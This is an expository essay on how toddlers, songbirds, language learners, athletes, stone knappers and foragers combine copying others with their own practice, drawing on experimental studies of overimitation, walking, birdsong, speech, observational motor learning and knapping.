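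Toddlers also learn from other toddlers. Hanna and Meltzoff (1993) trained a 14-month-old to perform particular actions on five objects, and let other children aged 14 to 18 months watch. The children copied the actions five minutes later. In a second experiment, children watched the trained child in the laboratory and copied the actions at home two days later. In a third, they saw the actions at day care and copied them at home. A parent who saw only what happened at home would not have known where the behaviour came from.

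Toddlers can learn by watching people who are not trying to teach them, though probably less efficiently. In *Why Do Child-Directed Interactions Support Imitative Learning in Young Children?*, 16 children aged 18 months saw an adult demonstrate actions directly to them, and another 16 watched a demonstration aimed at someone else. Both groups performed more of the actions afterwards than before, but the children the adult had addressed improved more.

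### What toddlers choose to copy

In a project for the US National Institute of Mental Health (1985), mothers trained in observation described what 24 children imitated over nine months in their second and third years. Most of the copying was immediate, which is also the kind a mother can most easily recognise. Delayed copying became more common as the children grew. Over the same period, they copied fewer expressions of emotion and fewer actions without a practical purpose, and more housework, self-care, caring for others, scolding and mannerisms.

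Much of this copying may teach the child nothing new. Toddlers who cannot yet talk often copy each other's familiar play actions, with smiles and eye contact, and their games last longer when they do. According to *Spontaneous cross-species imitation in interactions between chimpanzees and zoo visitors*, this copying is their main way of communicating with other toddlers, and it peaks between 18 and 24 months. A child who bangs a block because another has just banged one is keeping the game going with something she could already do. Counting all copies at this age would greatly overstate how much children learn from copying, so Barr and Hayne had good reason to count only new behaviours.

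Some psychologists think that infants also judge whether an action is worth copying. György Gergely and colleagues (2002) repeated Meltzoff's forehead demonstration with 14-month-olds. Most infants turned the light on with their foreheads if the demonstrator's hands had been free, but most used their hands if she had needed both of hers to hold a blanket around herself. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had reasoned that someone with free hands must have some purpose in using her head, whereas someone holding a blanket has no alternative.

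This would be impressive reasoning for a 14-month-old, and later work gives good grounds for doubt. Heimann and colleagues expected to find the same effect, but their infants copied the forehead touch no more often when the demonstrator's hands were visible than when they were covered. Markus Paulus and colleagues have offered a simpler explanation of the original result. An infant who leans forward needs her hands on the table for support. She could therefore make the movement she saw when the demonstrator's hands were also on the table, but would have tipped over if she had moved as the demonstrator did while clutching a blanket.

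There is better evidence that young children favour actions that achieve something. Óturai and colleagues showed infants of 12, 18 and 24 months two kinds of action with the same toy. One kind used the toy's properties, such as attaching a magnetic box to a plush cow, and the other was arbitrary, such as lifting the cow off the table. After half an hour of free play, the infants copied more of the first kind, but older infants copied more of the arbitrary actions than younger ones did. Hilbrink and colleagues (2013) likewise found that infants were selective at both 12 and 15 months, and that the older infants copied more unnecessary actions.

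### Copying steps that do nothing

Children copy more pointless actions as they get older, at least until they reach school age, even as they learn how objects work. Ana showed this kind of copying, called overimitation, when she tapped the lid of the box because her aunt had.

Horner and Whiten's study of chimpanzees and children made it well known that young children tend to copy even useless steps. A demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then got a reward out through a door at the front. The poking did nothing, because a barrier separated the hole from the reward. When the box was opaque, chimpanzees often poked the stick into the top as well. When it was transparent and they could see the barrier, they mostly skipped that step and went straight to the door. Three- and four-year-old children tended to copy the poking with both boxes.

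Younger children behave more like the chimpanzees. In *I wanna be like you*, Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025) gave 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months three boxes, each with a toy inside. An experimenter opened each box twice, using two necessary actions and one useless one. The infants copied 89 per cent of the necessary actions and 16 per cent of the useless ones. About 41 per cent of the infants copied a useless action on at least one box.

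These figures depend a good deal on how the researchers scored the infants' actions. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois treated the few infants who copied the useless action on the third box as statistical outliers and excluded them. When they also counted rough versions of a useless action, and useless actions performed after the infant had found the toy, the share who copied at least once rose to 71 per cent. However, infants who like shaking and lifting boxes will do some of these things without a demonstration, and the experiment had no group that received the boxes without one.

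Rates in other studies of toddlers vary widely, partly because the tasks differ. Howard and colleagues (2015) found that 19-month-olds copied 57 per cent of the irrelevant actions in a simpler, two-step task. In three studies of 18-month-olds, Óturai and colleagues found rates of roughly 8, 17 and 29 per cent. McGuigan and Whiten (2009) used a longer sequence, more like those given to preschoolers, and found rates of only 16 per cent at 23 months and 18 per cent at 30 months. The large increase in overimitation therefore seems to come after age two and a half, though younger children can overimitate a fair amount if the task is simple enough.

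Children overimitate to different degrees, and some people seem to start only later in life. Earlier research had suggested that the degree was much the same everywhere. Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), for example, found similar overimitation among children in an Australian city and in Bushman communities in southern Africa. But Berl and Hewlett (2015) pointed out that the non-Western groups in such studies had long been in close contact with Western culture. They tested the Aka, who live by hunting and gathering in the forests of the Central African Republic, and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu. Aka children overimitated very little, and most of those who got the reward used their own method. Aka adults copied many more of the useless steps, and Ngandu children fell between the two.

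Bonobos do not seem to overimitate. Clay and Tennie (2018) had bonobos and children aged three to five watch a person make meaningless gestures over a small box before opening it. Many of the children copied the gestures, but none of the bonobos did. *I wanna be like you* describes overimitation as apparently unique to humans, though it cites a recent review of work on other species. The university's press release, which Neuroscience News reprinted as *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet*, says that dogs also overimitate, but that no primates other than humans do.

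The bonobos may not have copied the gestures because they saw no point in them, or because they cannot copy gestures of that kind. Horner and Whiten's result with chimpanzees is easier to interpret. Their chimpanzees were able to copy the useless step, since they did so when they could not see inside the box, but the same animals usually left it out once they could see that it achieved nothing.

### Why children overimitate

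Lyons and colleagues (2007) think that children copy unnecessary steps because they make a mistake about causes. On this view, a child who watches an adult deliberately do something to an object automatically assumes that the action is necessary, and she cannot easily set this belief aside. Lyons and colleagues first taught preschoolers to point out unnecessary steps, praising correct answers, and later told them plainly to leave such steps out. The children still copied them. Whiten and colleagues suggest, more mildly, that the child assumes the odd step serves some purpose she has not understood. This assumption is sensible when she cannot see inside the box, and for much of what adults do.

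Stengelin and colleagues (2019) found in several cultural groups that the demonstrator's presence affects how much children overimitate. A mistaken belief about causes should not produce this difference, because a child who believes that tapping opens the box should tap it whether or not the demonstrator is still there. Preschoolers in an experiment by Gruber and colleagues (2019) copied more useless steps from a member of their own "team" than from someone outside it. Speidel and colleagues (2021) found that children overimitate even when they know a more efficient method. Adults also overimitate, including some who do not know they are in an experiment.

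These findings suggest that children overimitate to be like the demonstrator, or to be liked, though some of the evidence is inconsistent. In one experiment, five- and six-year-olds copied more accurately after members of their own group had excluded them from a game, as if to win back acceptance. But Testa and colleagues (2025) found this pattern only in younger preschoolers, and the reverse in older ones. Results are also mixed on whether autistic children, some of whom find social life difficult, overimitate less.

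Dragon and Poulin-Dubois tested the social explanation by offering their infants toys from a woman and a robot on a screen. They expected infants who preferred the woman's toys to overimitate more, but found no such link. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the infants as a group chose the woman's toys 51 per cent of the time, so we can't learn much from their choices about their wish to belong. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois say they have since found that four-and-a-half-year-olds who overimitate more also tend to prefer children of their own gender and ethnicity. They had not yet published that result when they announced the infant study.

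A third possibility is that children take the demonstration to show how one ought to open the box. Meltzoff and Williamson compare this to a guest at a formal dinner who glances at the host to see which of three forks is the correct one, though all three would work. Ben Kenward (2012) found that preschoolers who had learned a useless step protested when a puppet left it out. A child who only wanted the demonstrator to like her would have little reason to correct a puppet, and one who thought the step was physically necessary could wait for the puppet to fail.

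The explanations can each be true in different situations, and a child who cannot see inside a box has good reason to copy everything. But when preschoolers can see that a step does nothing, social motives and rules explain their behaviour better than a mistake about causes. This also fits the increase with age, since children learn more about what other people expect of them as they learn how boxes work. It may also explain the Aka findings, because Aka adults leave young children unusually free to do things their own way, which would give the children less reason than most to think there is a right way to open a box.

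## What is copied and what is practised in walking, speech and birdsong

A child who watches someone poke a stick into a box and open its door already knows how to poke and pull, so the demonstration gives her most of what she needs. Walking and talking are harder. A baby can watch people walk for a year and still fall over when she tries. Walking, birdsong and speech all take months of practice, but they differ in how much the learner needs from others.

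### Walking

In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) measured how much walking practice infants get. They filmed 12- to 19-month-olds during free play, mostly in a laboratory playroom and for an hour at most. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* reported this as 14,208 steps and 102 falls a day. Those totals are exactly six times the hourly figures, so they hold only if infants keep up the same rate for six hours a day.

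Toddlers' walking practice has little structure. *Development (of Walking)* (Adolph, Hoch and Cole, 2018) reports that 30 to 50 per cent of their bouts of walking last three steps or fewer, and 73 per cent of their paths curve. They often stop without reaching anything in particular. Over time their steps become longer, narrower and more even. The number of days since an infant started walking predicts her skill better than her age or body size does, which suggests that infants learn to walk rather than simply grow into it.

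It is odd that infants take up walking at all, because most of them can already crawl well and their first attempts at walking are terrible. Perhaps they want to move like everyone else. But Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014), in *The Costs and Benefits of Development*, point out that even bad walking takes an infant further than good crawling. They compared 12-month-olds who were experienced crawlers with others who had just begun to walk:

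| Average per hour | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent moving | 20% | 33% |
| Steps | 636 | 1,456 |
| Distance | 100 m | 297 m |
| Falls | 17 | 32 |
| Steps for each fall | 37 | 46 |

New walkers fall nearly twice as often as crawlers, but only because they move so much more. They can also see the room, whereas crawlers mostly see the floor in front of their hands. At 13 months, walkers carry objects about 43 times an hour and crawlers about 6 times. An infant can discover these benefits in her first weeks of walking without watching anybody. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda say nobody knows why infants start walking, and they mention imitation as one possible reason.

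Infants also have to discover for themselves what their legs can do. Experienced crawlers can judge to within about 2 degrees whether a slope is too steep for them. But new walkers stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75 per cent of trials, and an experimenter had to catch them. The infants had presumably watched adults deal with slopes and stairs for a year, but watching could not teach them the limits of their own balance.

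Blind children are the closest available test of whether infants need to see people walking, and they generally do learn to walk. Ambrose-Zaken, in *Beyond Hand's Reach*, describes visually impaired toddlers who keep holding furniture or someone's hand long after the usual age. She attributes this to balance, because they can't steady themselves by eye as sighted toddlers can and need something to touch. If she is right, they are held back more by a lack of feedback than by having no one to copy.

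Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda also mention a family in Turkey in which several adult siblings walked on their hands and feet, perhaps partly because they lacked encouragement or upright models. But their parents and other siblings walked upright, and the affected siblings had a brain disorder that impairs balance, so the family is poor evidence about the importance of models.

Babies may need some practice before they can learn much by watching. Medical Xpress' *Insight into how infants learn to walk* (2017) describes an experiment by Vincent Reid and colleagues in which a short period of stepping practice changed how ten-week-olds perceived other people's walking. This fits Heyes's theory that babies link the sight of an action with the motor command for it by performing the action themselves.

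Adults affect when infants walk, most clearly through how they handle them. In parts of Africa and the Caribbean, caregivers exercise babies vigorously and train them to step, and the babies walk earlier than Western norms. Hopkins and Westra found in *Maternal handling and motor development* (1988) that one such Jamaican routine specifically affected early gross motor skills, the large movements of the body. Parents who exercise their babies may differ from other parents in other ways, but Adolph, Hoch and Cole report that infants randomly assigned to a few minutes of daily stepping or posture practice also walked earlier.

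Restricting infants' movement has the opposite effect. In Tajikistan, many babies spend long stretches in a gahvora, a cradle that binds their limbs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Culture is Bound to Shape Motor Development*, Tajik babies who spent more hours in the cradle tended to crawl and walk later, though all the children had caught up by age four. Like other babies, they live among people who walk, so a lack of models cannot explain the delay. Across cultures, first steps can come as early as 8 months or as late as two or three years, according to Science News' *Culture helps shape when babies learn to walk*.

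Other people therefore give an infant encouragement, chances to practise and somewhere to walk to. They may also give her the idea of walking. But she doesn't need to remember what good walking looks like to improve, because she can feel herself falling.

### Birdsong

A young male zebra finch cannot judge his singing this way, because no note is wrong in itself. His song should resemble that of an adult male he heard when he was young, usually his father, so he has to get his standard from another bird. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, give the usual timetable:

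1. For about 30 days he does not sing. He listens to his tutor, and has usually memorised the song by day 35.
2. From about day 30 to day 40 he produces subsong, a formless warbling that researchers often compare to a baby's babbling.
3. From about day 40 to day 90 he sings recognisable syllables that vary from one attempt to the next. He compares what he hears himself sing with his memory of the tutor, and gradually gets closer to it.
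4. At about day 90 his song settles into a form that changes little afterwards.

Copying and practice barely overlap in time. Kasdin and colleagues isolated six young male birds when they were about 47 days old, before most of their practice. The birds went on refining their songs for weeks with no tutor to listen to.

A finch makes a great many attempts at its song. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) recorded one adult singing the same syllable 49,716 times in 23 days, or more than 2,000 times a day.

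Older experiments show that a bird needs both a memory of the song and practice at singing it. Chaffinches that William Thorpe reared out of earshot of adults in the 1950s sang songs of roughly normal length but with little of the normal structure. Masakazu Konishi (1965) let young white-crowned sparrows hear adult song, then deafened them before they began to practise it. They could have memorised the song, but they could not hear their own attempts, and they never produced anything like it. Sparrows that he deafened as adults kept singing much as before, but adult zebra finches gradually lose their songs after deafening, so they seem to need to keep hearing themselves sing.

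Only part of the standard comes from the tutor. Makoto Araki and colleagues (2016) found that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches.

#### How the finch scores its own attempts

To improve by trial and error, the finch needs some measure of how good each attempt was, and dopamine seems to provide it. In mammals, the brain cells that release dopamine fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Gadagkar and colleagues asked whether similar cells respond to mistakes in singing, when no food or other reward is at stake.

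Researchers recorded 125 cells in 26 adult zebra finches. About half the times a bird sang a chosen syllable, they played a 50-millisecond sound over it, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. In 17 of the cells, firing dropped by about 75 per cent after a distorted syllable and rose by about 77 per cent after an undistorted one. Of the 14 cells they could trace to Area X, a part of the brain that finches need for learning song, 13 responded to these errors.

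The error response does not seem to have been just a reaction to an unpleasant noise, because the cells did not distinguish between clean and distorted versions when the birds listened to recordings of their own songs. Finches may even like the noise. In *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, noise bursts of the kind that make a finch change its singing also made birds prefer the place where they heard them.

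The cells also took account of what the bird expected. Gadagkar and colleagues distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. A clean version of the first syllable raised firing by 67 per cent, but a clean version of the second, which was less of a surprise, raised it by only 22 per cent. Reinforcement learning systems often use a signal of this kind. If $q$ is the quality of an attempt and $V$ is the quality the learner expects, the error signal is

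$$\delta = q - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\delta$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the expectation changes. Suppose a young finch expects a quality of 4 and sings a 5. The signal is +1, and if $\alpha$ is 0.1, his expectation rises to 4.1. A month later, when he expects an 8, the same attempt gives a signal of −3. An attempt that counted as progress now counts as a mistake, which keeps pushing him to improve.

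Kasdin and colleagues found the same pattern in young birds practising naturally. They measured dopamine in Area X as the six males sang, and compared each attempt at a syllable with the previous eleven. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Later that day, the birds' songs tended to be closer to the versions that had come with more dopamine.

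This does not yet prove that dopamine drives the learning, because nobody had altered the dopamine during this natural practice. Experiments on adult birds make that explanation more likely. When researchers stimulated the dopamine supply to Area X each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, the bird began to sing it higher. Kasdin and colleagues also judged the quality of an attempt by how close it came to the bird's own adult song, not to his tutor's. But when a young bird was adding a feature of the tutor's syllable to his own, attempts that contained the feature came with more dopamine.

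Researchers are less sure how a bird uses its memory of a song to score its own attempts. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose that the memory itself does the scoring. In their computer model, a network of simulated brain cells learns to cancel out the tutor's song, much as noise-cancelling headphones cancel an engine's hum. The network later cancels most of the sound when the bird sings correctly, but when he sings something else, some activity is left over and serves as the measure of error. A simple reinforcement learning agent that used this error as its score learned to reproduce the sounds of real adult songs.

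Learners copy the standard they aim for and work out how to meet it by trial and error. A tutor's song doesn't show a young finch which muscles to move, but once he has memorised it he can learn to sing it without the tutor. His finished song is a copy, but someone who counted immediate copies, as researchers do with babies, would find none while he practised alone.

### Speech

Speech, too, is partly copied and partly practised. A child has to learn from other people that English speakers call a certain animal a "dog". But she cannot see most of what a speaker's tongue is doing, and few parents could describe it, so she has to find the movements by making sounds and listening to them.

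Children can know what a word should sound like before they can say it. In 1960 Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a child who called his plastic fish a "fis". When an adult asked whether it was his "fis", he said no, it was his "fis", still mispronouncing the word. He accepted the name only when the adult pronounced it "fish".

Babies practise making sounds long before they say words. Adolph, Hoch and Cole note that they babble even when nobody else is around. Kimbrough Oller and Rebecca Eilers (1988) compared 21 hearing infants with 9 deaf ones. All the hearing infants produced well-formed syllables such as "ba" by 10 months, and none of the deaf infants did. This contradicted an earlier belief that deaf babies babble just like hearing ones, which would have meant that early babbling needs no model. So babies make sounds without hearing others, but hearing matters a great deal for turning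 those sounds into syllables.

Deafness prevents a baby from hearing other people or herself, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of practice the way Konishi's experiment did. But Laura Petitto and Paula Marentette (1991) showed that babbling depends on the language around a baby. They studied two deaf infants whose parents used sign language, and found that the infants babbled with their hands, repeating meaningless movements built from the elements of signs.

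Parents also help an infant judge her sounds, while a finch can judge its own song without help. When an infant makes a sound, her parents often respond at once. Adolph, Hoch and Cole report that she makes less mature sounds if these responses come late or at moments unrelated to her sounds. Her practice therefore depends on how other people react as well as on how well she matches a remembered sound.

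Copying words aloud seems to help children learn to talk, but they don't need to do much of it. Elise Masur found that infants who more often imitated words that were new to them tended to have larger vocabularies later on. Imitation may not be the cause, because a child with a good ear for speech would probably be better at both imitating and learning words. Lois Bloom and colleagues (1974) followed six children, some of whom imitated a lot of what they heard and others hardly any, and all six learned to talk. The children who did imitate mostly repeated words and constructions they were still learning, and seldom ones they already knew.

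### What children add to the language they hear

Children also say things they cannot have copied from adults, such as "goed" and "breaked". Psychologists call this overregularisation, because the child applies the regular "-ed" ending to an irregular verb. *Overregularization in language acquisition* (Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, 1992) examined 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs by 83 children and found a median error rate of 2.5 per cent. *Why do children say "breaked"?* (Marcus, 1996) gives an average of 4.2 per cent for preschoolers, falling to 1 per cent by fourth grade. Adults make the error about once in 25,000 opportunities.

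Children usually get irregular verbs right for some time before their first error. They start saying "goed" at about the age when they begin to add "-ed" to regular verbs reliably. Marcus and colleagues think that a child first searches her memory for the irregular form and adds "-ed" if she cannot find one. The more often parents use an irregular form, the less often their children get it wrong. So a child could stop saying "goed" because she has heard "went" often enough, even if no one corrects her.

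Michael Maratsos disputes how minor these errors are. In *More overregularizations after all* (2000), he argues that the average error rate would be low for most children even if they treated "goed" as an alternative to "went". He also describes a boy called Abe who made these errors far more often than most children. But neither Abe nor the other children could have learned the errors by copying adults.

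Errors such as "goed" show that children don't learn language only by rote. They don't prove, as is often claimed, that children don't learn it by imitation, because a learner trained only to reproduce adult forms can generalise from them and get some wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network on pairs such as "walk" and "walked", and it produced errors of this kind although it contained no explicit rule.

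Marcus doubts that children generalise as such networks do. A network might produce "growed" because "grow" sounds like "glow", but children are no more likely to make errors with irregular verbs that resemble regular ones. German plurals are an even harder case for the networks. Fewer than 10 per cent of German nouns take "-s" in the plural, yet children often add it to nouns that don't take it. The dispute is about whether children generalise with a rule or by resemblance. Neither is trial and error in the usual sense, because children start saying "goed" without being rewarded for it.

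Deaf children whose parents can hear and do not know a sign language have no language they can copy, so they invent gestures of their own, known as home sign. Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander (1998) compared four such children in the United States and four in Taiwan with their mothers. The children joined gestures into sentences with a consistent structure, and these sentences were more like those of the children in the other country than like their own mothers' gestures. The mothers mostly used one gesture at a time, alongside speech.

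Deaf children in Nicaragua created a language after a special school opened in Managua in 1977. Few deaf Nicaraguans had known one another before then. The teachers concentrated on Spanish, but the pupils developed a shared system of gestures, which younger children then learned and changed. Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) asked signers of different ages to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a hill. The older signers often showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. People who had joined the school later more often made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. They had learned from signers who usually combined the two, so they could not simply have copied the separation.

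Olga Fehér and colleagues (2009) found something similar in zebra finches. Birds that grow up without a tutor sing abnormal songs. When young birds learned from these isolates, they copied the songs but made them slightly more normal, and within three or four generations the songs resembled those of wild finches.

The Nicaraguan children still needed to copy one another. Deaf children who use home sign without a signing community develop much less of a language.

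## What watching adds to practice in crafts, foraging and sport

A young zebra finch listens to his tutor for weeks and then practises alone for weeks more. Similarly, adults who want to learn a skill often start by watching others. In a survey of 500 people reported in *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018), 63 per cent said that watching others was the first kind of help they looked for, and 72 per cent thought it was the most effective.

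### Confidence from watching videos

Kardas and O'Brien suspected that people overrate how much they learn by watching. In three experiments, people watched a short video of a skill either once or 20 times in a row. The researchers then compared how well viewers expected to do on their first attempt with how well they did.

One video showed a dart hitting the bull's-eye. Another showed the moonwalk, a dance step in which the dancer slides backwards while seeming to walk forwards. For this task, 100 strangers rated each attempt at the moonwalk. The third video showed a computer game in which players trace a maze on a trackpad with up and down reversed.

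| Task | Expected after 1 viewing | Expected after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts (points out of 100) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (rating out of 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (per cent match) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

People who watched 20 times expected to do better in all three tasks, but did not do significantly better in any of them. The experiments could have missed a small gain. In darts, for example, the results are compatible with a real improvement of up to about 5 points, but people expected 9.

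Other experiments suggest that the extra confidence comes from following what the performer does, and not just from seeing the trick succeed. People who watched someone pull a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes 20 times rated their own chances higher than people who watched once. Reading instructions for the same length of time, a minute, made little difference. When Kardas and O'Brien cropped the performer out of the video, repeated viewing no longer significantly increased how much people felt they had learned.

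People who only watch an action don't find out what it feels like to do it. In one experiment, visitors to a museum watched a man juggle bowling pins 20 times. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling them, and their average rating of how much they had learned fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale. Visitors who instead wrote out the steps, or read how heavy the pins were, hardly changed their ratings.

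These experiments do not show that watching is useless. Everyone saw the video at least once, so the experiments did not measure what people learned from the first viewing, and people may learn most of what they can from a six-second moonwalk video the first time they see it. The experiments also tested only the first attempt, and Kardas and O'Brien point out that people who watch a lot might learn faster once they start to practise.

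### Watching and practising together

In *Observational modeling effects for movement dynamics and movement outcome measures*, Ashford, Bennett and Davids (2006) combined the results of many experiments that compared people who watched a demonstration and practised with people who only practised. Watching improved the form of people's movements by 0.77 of a standard deviation, but the outcome, such as the accuracy of a throw, by only 0.17. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who watched had better form than about 78 per cent of those who only practised, and a better outcome than about 57 per cent.

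The result for form overstates the benefit of watching, because researchers judged form by how closely people matched the demonstrator, and people who had never seen the demonstrator could not know what to match. The result for outcome is a fairer measure of what watching adds to skill.

The benefit also depended on the task. Watching helped most when people had to perform several actions in order, improving the outcome by 0.61 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.10 for single actions such as a throw. This makes sense, because the order of the steps is easier to see than the force behind a throw.

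Ashford and colleagues favour a theory that the movement researchers Scully and Newell developed in the 1980s. On this theory, a demonstration mainly shows how the parts of the body move in relation to one another. A beginner first has to find a workable pattern of movement, which a demonstration can supply. Later she has to adjust its speed and force to suit the situation, and for this she depends more on practice and on seeing her results.

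The figures fit this theory but are a weak test of it, because they do not compare beginners with more advanced learners. Many of the studies also had fewer than 20 participants, and the figures cover performance during training, not what people remembered days later.

Children and adults seem to learn different things from demonstrations. *Developmental effects influencing observational modelling* (Ashford, Davids and Bennett, 2007) covers 55 studies. In these, watching improved adults' form by 0.80 of a standard deviation but did not improve their outcomes. It improved children's outcomes by 0.48 and their form by a non-significant 0.24. Adults may already have known how to achieve the outcome, while children still had to find a way.

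Children match the form of a movement less than adults do, even though preschoolers readily copy useless steps. Both can be true because a child can copy a step without copying exactly how someone moves. Ana can tap the lid because her aunt tapped it, and still hold the stick in her own way.

Demonstrations also seem to help in ordinary lessons. *Use of Observational Learning to Promote Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education* reviews 14 studies that compared pupils who had demonstrations with pupils who did not. In 11 of them, demonstrations improved pupils' skills, in sports including gymnastics, swimming and badminton.

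#### Learning to reach against a push

The effects of watching and of practice are easier to separate in simple reaching tasks. In a typical experiment, someone reaches for a target while holding a robotic handle that pushes her hand sideways. At first she misses, but over many attempts she learns to push back by the right amount. Other people watch her improve and then try the task themselves.

*A systematic review of observational practice for adaptation of reaching movements* (Rudisch, Holzhauer and colleagues, 2024) covers 18 studies of this kind, with 1,029 young adults. Some used a cursor that moved at an angle to the hand instead of a handle that pushed. People who had watched did 2.16 standard deviations better than people who had neither watched nor practised, but 4.38 standard deviations worse than people who had practised.

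When the handle stopped pushing, people who had practised veered the other way for a while because they were still compensating for the push, but people who had only watched did not. Rudisch and colleagues suggest that watching teaches the brain which commands to send to the muscles, but not how the movement will feel. This would also explain why holding the juggling pins changed people's minds.

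Watching can teach people something about forces they have never felt. Andrew Mattar and Paul Gribble (2005) found that people who had watched someone adapt to a handle that pushed to one side did worse when it pushed them to the other side. They had evidently learned to compensate in a particular direction, although they had only seen an arm moving.

### Making stone tools

Stone toolmaking is a good test of what watching can teach because the basic action looks simple. A toolmaker, or knapper, hits one stone with a harder one to knock off a sharp flake. Human ancestors were making such flakes about 2.6 million years ago, in what archaeologists call the Oldowan industry.

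Thomas Morgan and colleagues (2015) tested how well 184 adults could pass this skill along chains, in which each learner became the tutor of the next. They compared five conditions:

- In reverse engineering, learners saw finished flakes but not how the tutor made them.
- In imitation or emulation, learners watched the tutor work, but the two could not interact.
- In basic teaching, the tutor could also help, for example by slowing down or correcting the learner's grip.
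- In gestural teaching, the two could also use gestures.
- In verbal teaching, they could also talk.

The researchers measured performance in six ways, including the number and quality of the flakes. Teaching improved performance, especially when people could talk, but watching without teaching was no better than reverse engineering. The added benefit of talking is less certain, since *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* notes that it was not always statistically significant.

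In *Teaching to make stone tools*, Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017) studied 30 beginners, who all worked on blocks of the same shape and size. Those who could only watch an expert struggled to land successful blows, while those who also got help through gestures or speech did better.

To remove a flake from a stone, a knapper has to strike hard enough and close to an edge where the surfaces meet at less than a right angle. A beginner watching an expert sees an arm swing and a flake come off, but may not notice that the expert first turned the stone to find a suitable edge. A tutor can point to the right spot or explain why the beginner's last blow failed.

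Learners in Morgan's experiment had only minutes with their tutors, so they might have learned more from watching if they had alternated it with practice. The experiment shows that people learn little about knapping from a short demonstration, but they could learn much more from long exposure to skilled knappers.

#### Making flakes without a model

People can also discover how to make simple flakes by themselves. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) left 28 adults alone, one at a time, for four hours with a reward in a box held shut by a rope. Each had a granite block, a river cobble and a piece of glass they could break, but nobody told them to make a tool.

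Questionnaires afterwards showed that 25 of the 28 participants had never seen anyone knap. All 25 used at least one knapping technique, and 22 made and used a cutting tool without help. Across all 28, the first successful toolmaking came after 36 minutes on average. Two had never heard of stone tools, and they made their first cutting tools after 21 and 23 minutes.

Snyder and colleagues argue that earlier experiments had shown only that teaching helps people learn to knap, not that they need it. Modern adults, at least, do not seem to need it to make simple flakes. But these adults had grown up knowing that broken glass cuts, most had seen stone tools before, and the rope gave them an obvious reason to want something sharp. The experiment therefore shows that they could find the technique themselves, but not that early humans would have thought of making cutting tools without help from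 others.

#### Months of practice with an instructor

Hand axes are much harder to make. The knapper has to thin the stone on both faces while keeping its outline even, and each bad blow changes what she can do next. Justin Pargeter and colleagues (2019) trained participants from a group of 26 people who had never knapped. They received up to 90 hours of training over several months, with help from an expert instructor.

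Their progress depended on much more than watching an expert. Pargeter and colleagues stress support from other people, as well as the motivation, persistence and self-control to keep going through many failures. Even 90 hours is less than the hundreds Heyes reports for hand axes. These learners could watch and question an expert from the beginning, so a lack of instruction cannot explain why they needed so much practice. But the study had no group without an instructor, so we can't tell how much longer they would have taken alone, or whether they would have learned at all.

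### Learning to hunt and gather

Children in foraging societies learn skills over years, and no researcher controls when they watch and when they practise. Sheina Lew-Levy and colleagues (2017) reviewed 58 publications on the subject in *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*. Parents take infants on foraging trips and give them small versions of tools. Older children join mixed-age playgroups, where they learn by playing, watching and taking part in real work. By late childhood they can make simple tools, gather plants and hunt small animals.

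Adults do more direct teaching once children reach adolescence and start to learn harder skills, such as hunting large animals and making complex tools. Much of this teaching therefore comes after a lot of watching and practice. A boy who has spent years shooting at birds with a small bow has probably solved many of the problems of using a bow by the time a hunter begins to teach him about larger game.

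Societies differ in how much they teach. For *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers* (2021), Lew-Levy, Ringen and colleagues interviewed Hadza in Tanzania and BaYaka in the Republic of Congo about how they had learned these skills. The BaYaka were more likely than the Hadza to say that someone had taught them, and less likely to say they had learned by watching. People may misremember how they learned a skill as children, but the comparison is a reason not to treat one foraging society as typical of all.

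#### Hunting skill after the basics

Hunters keep improving after they know the basic method, though perhaps by less than researchers once thought. In *The life history of human foraging*, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) used about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites to estimate that the average hunter's skill peaks at 33. He already has 89 per cent of that peak skill at 18, and stays at or above that level until after 56.

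On these figures, the average hunter gets about 12 per cent better between 18 and 33. Seeing the basic method a few more times is unlikely to explain this. Some of the improvement probably comes from practice at finding animals and predicting what they will do. But Koster and colleagues point out that strength and ecological knowledge also level off at about this age, so we can't attribute the whole gain to practice. A hunter in his twenties can also keep learning from older hunters.

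Estimated peaks at individual sites vary widely around the average, from age 24 to 45. More than 14,000 of the records come from one group, the Aché of Paraguay. The figure for 18-year-olds also rests on limited evidence, because only 7 per cent of the records come from people under 20, according to *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*.

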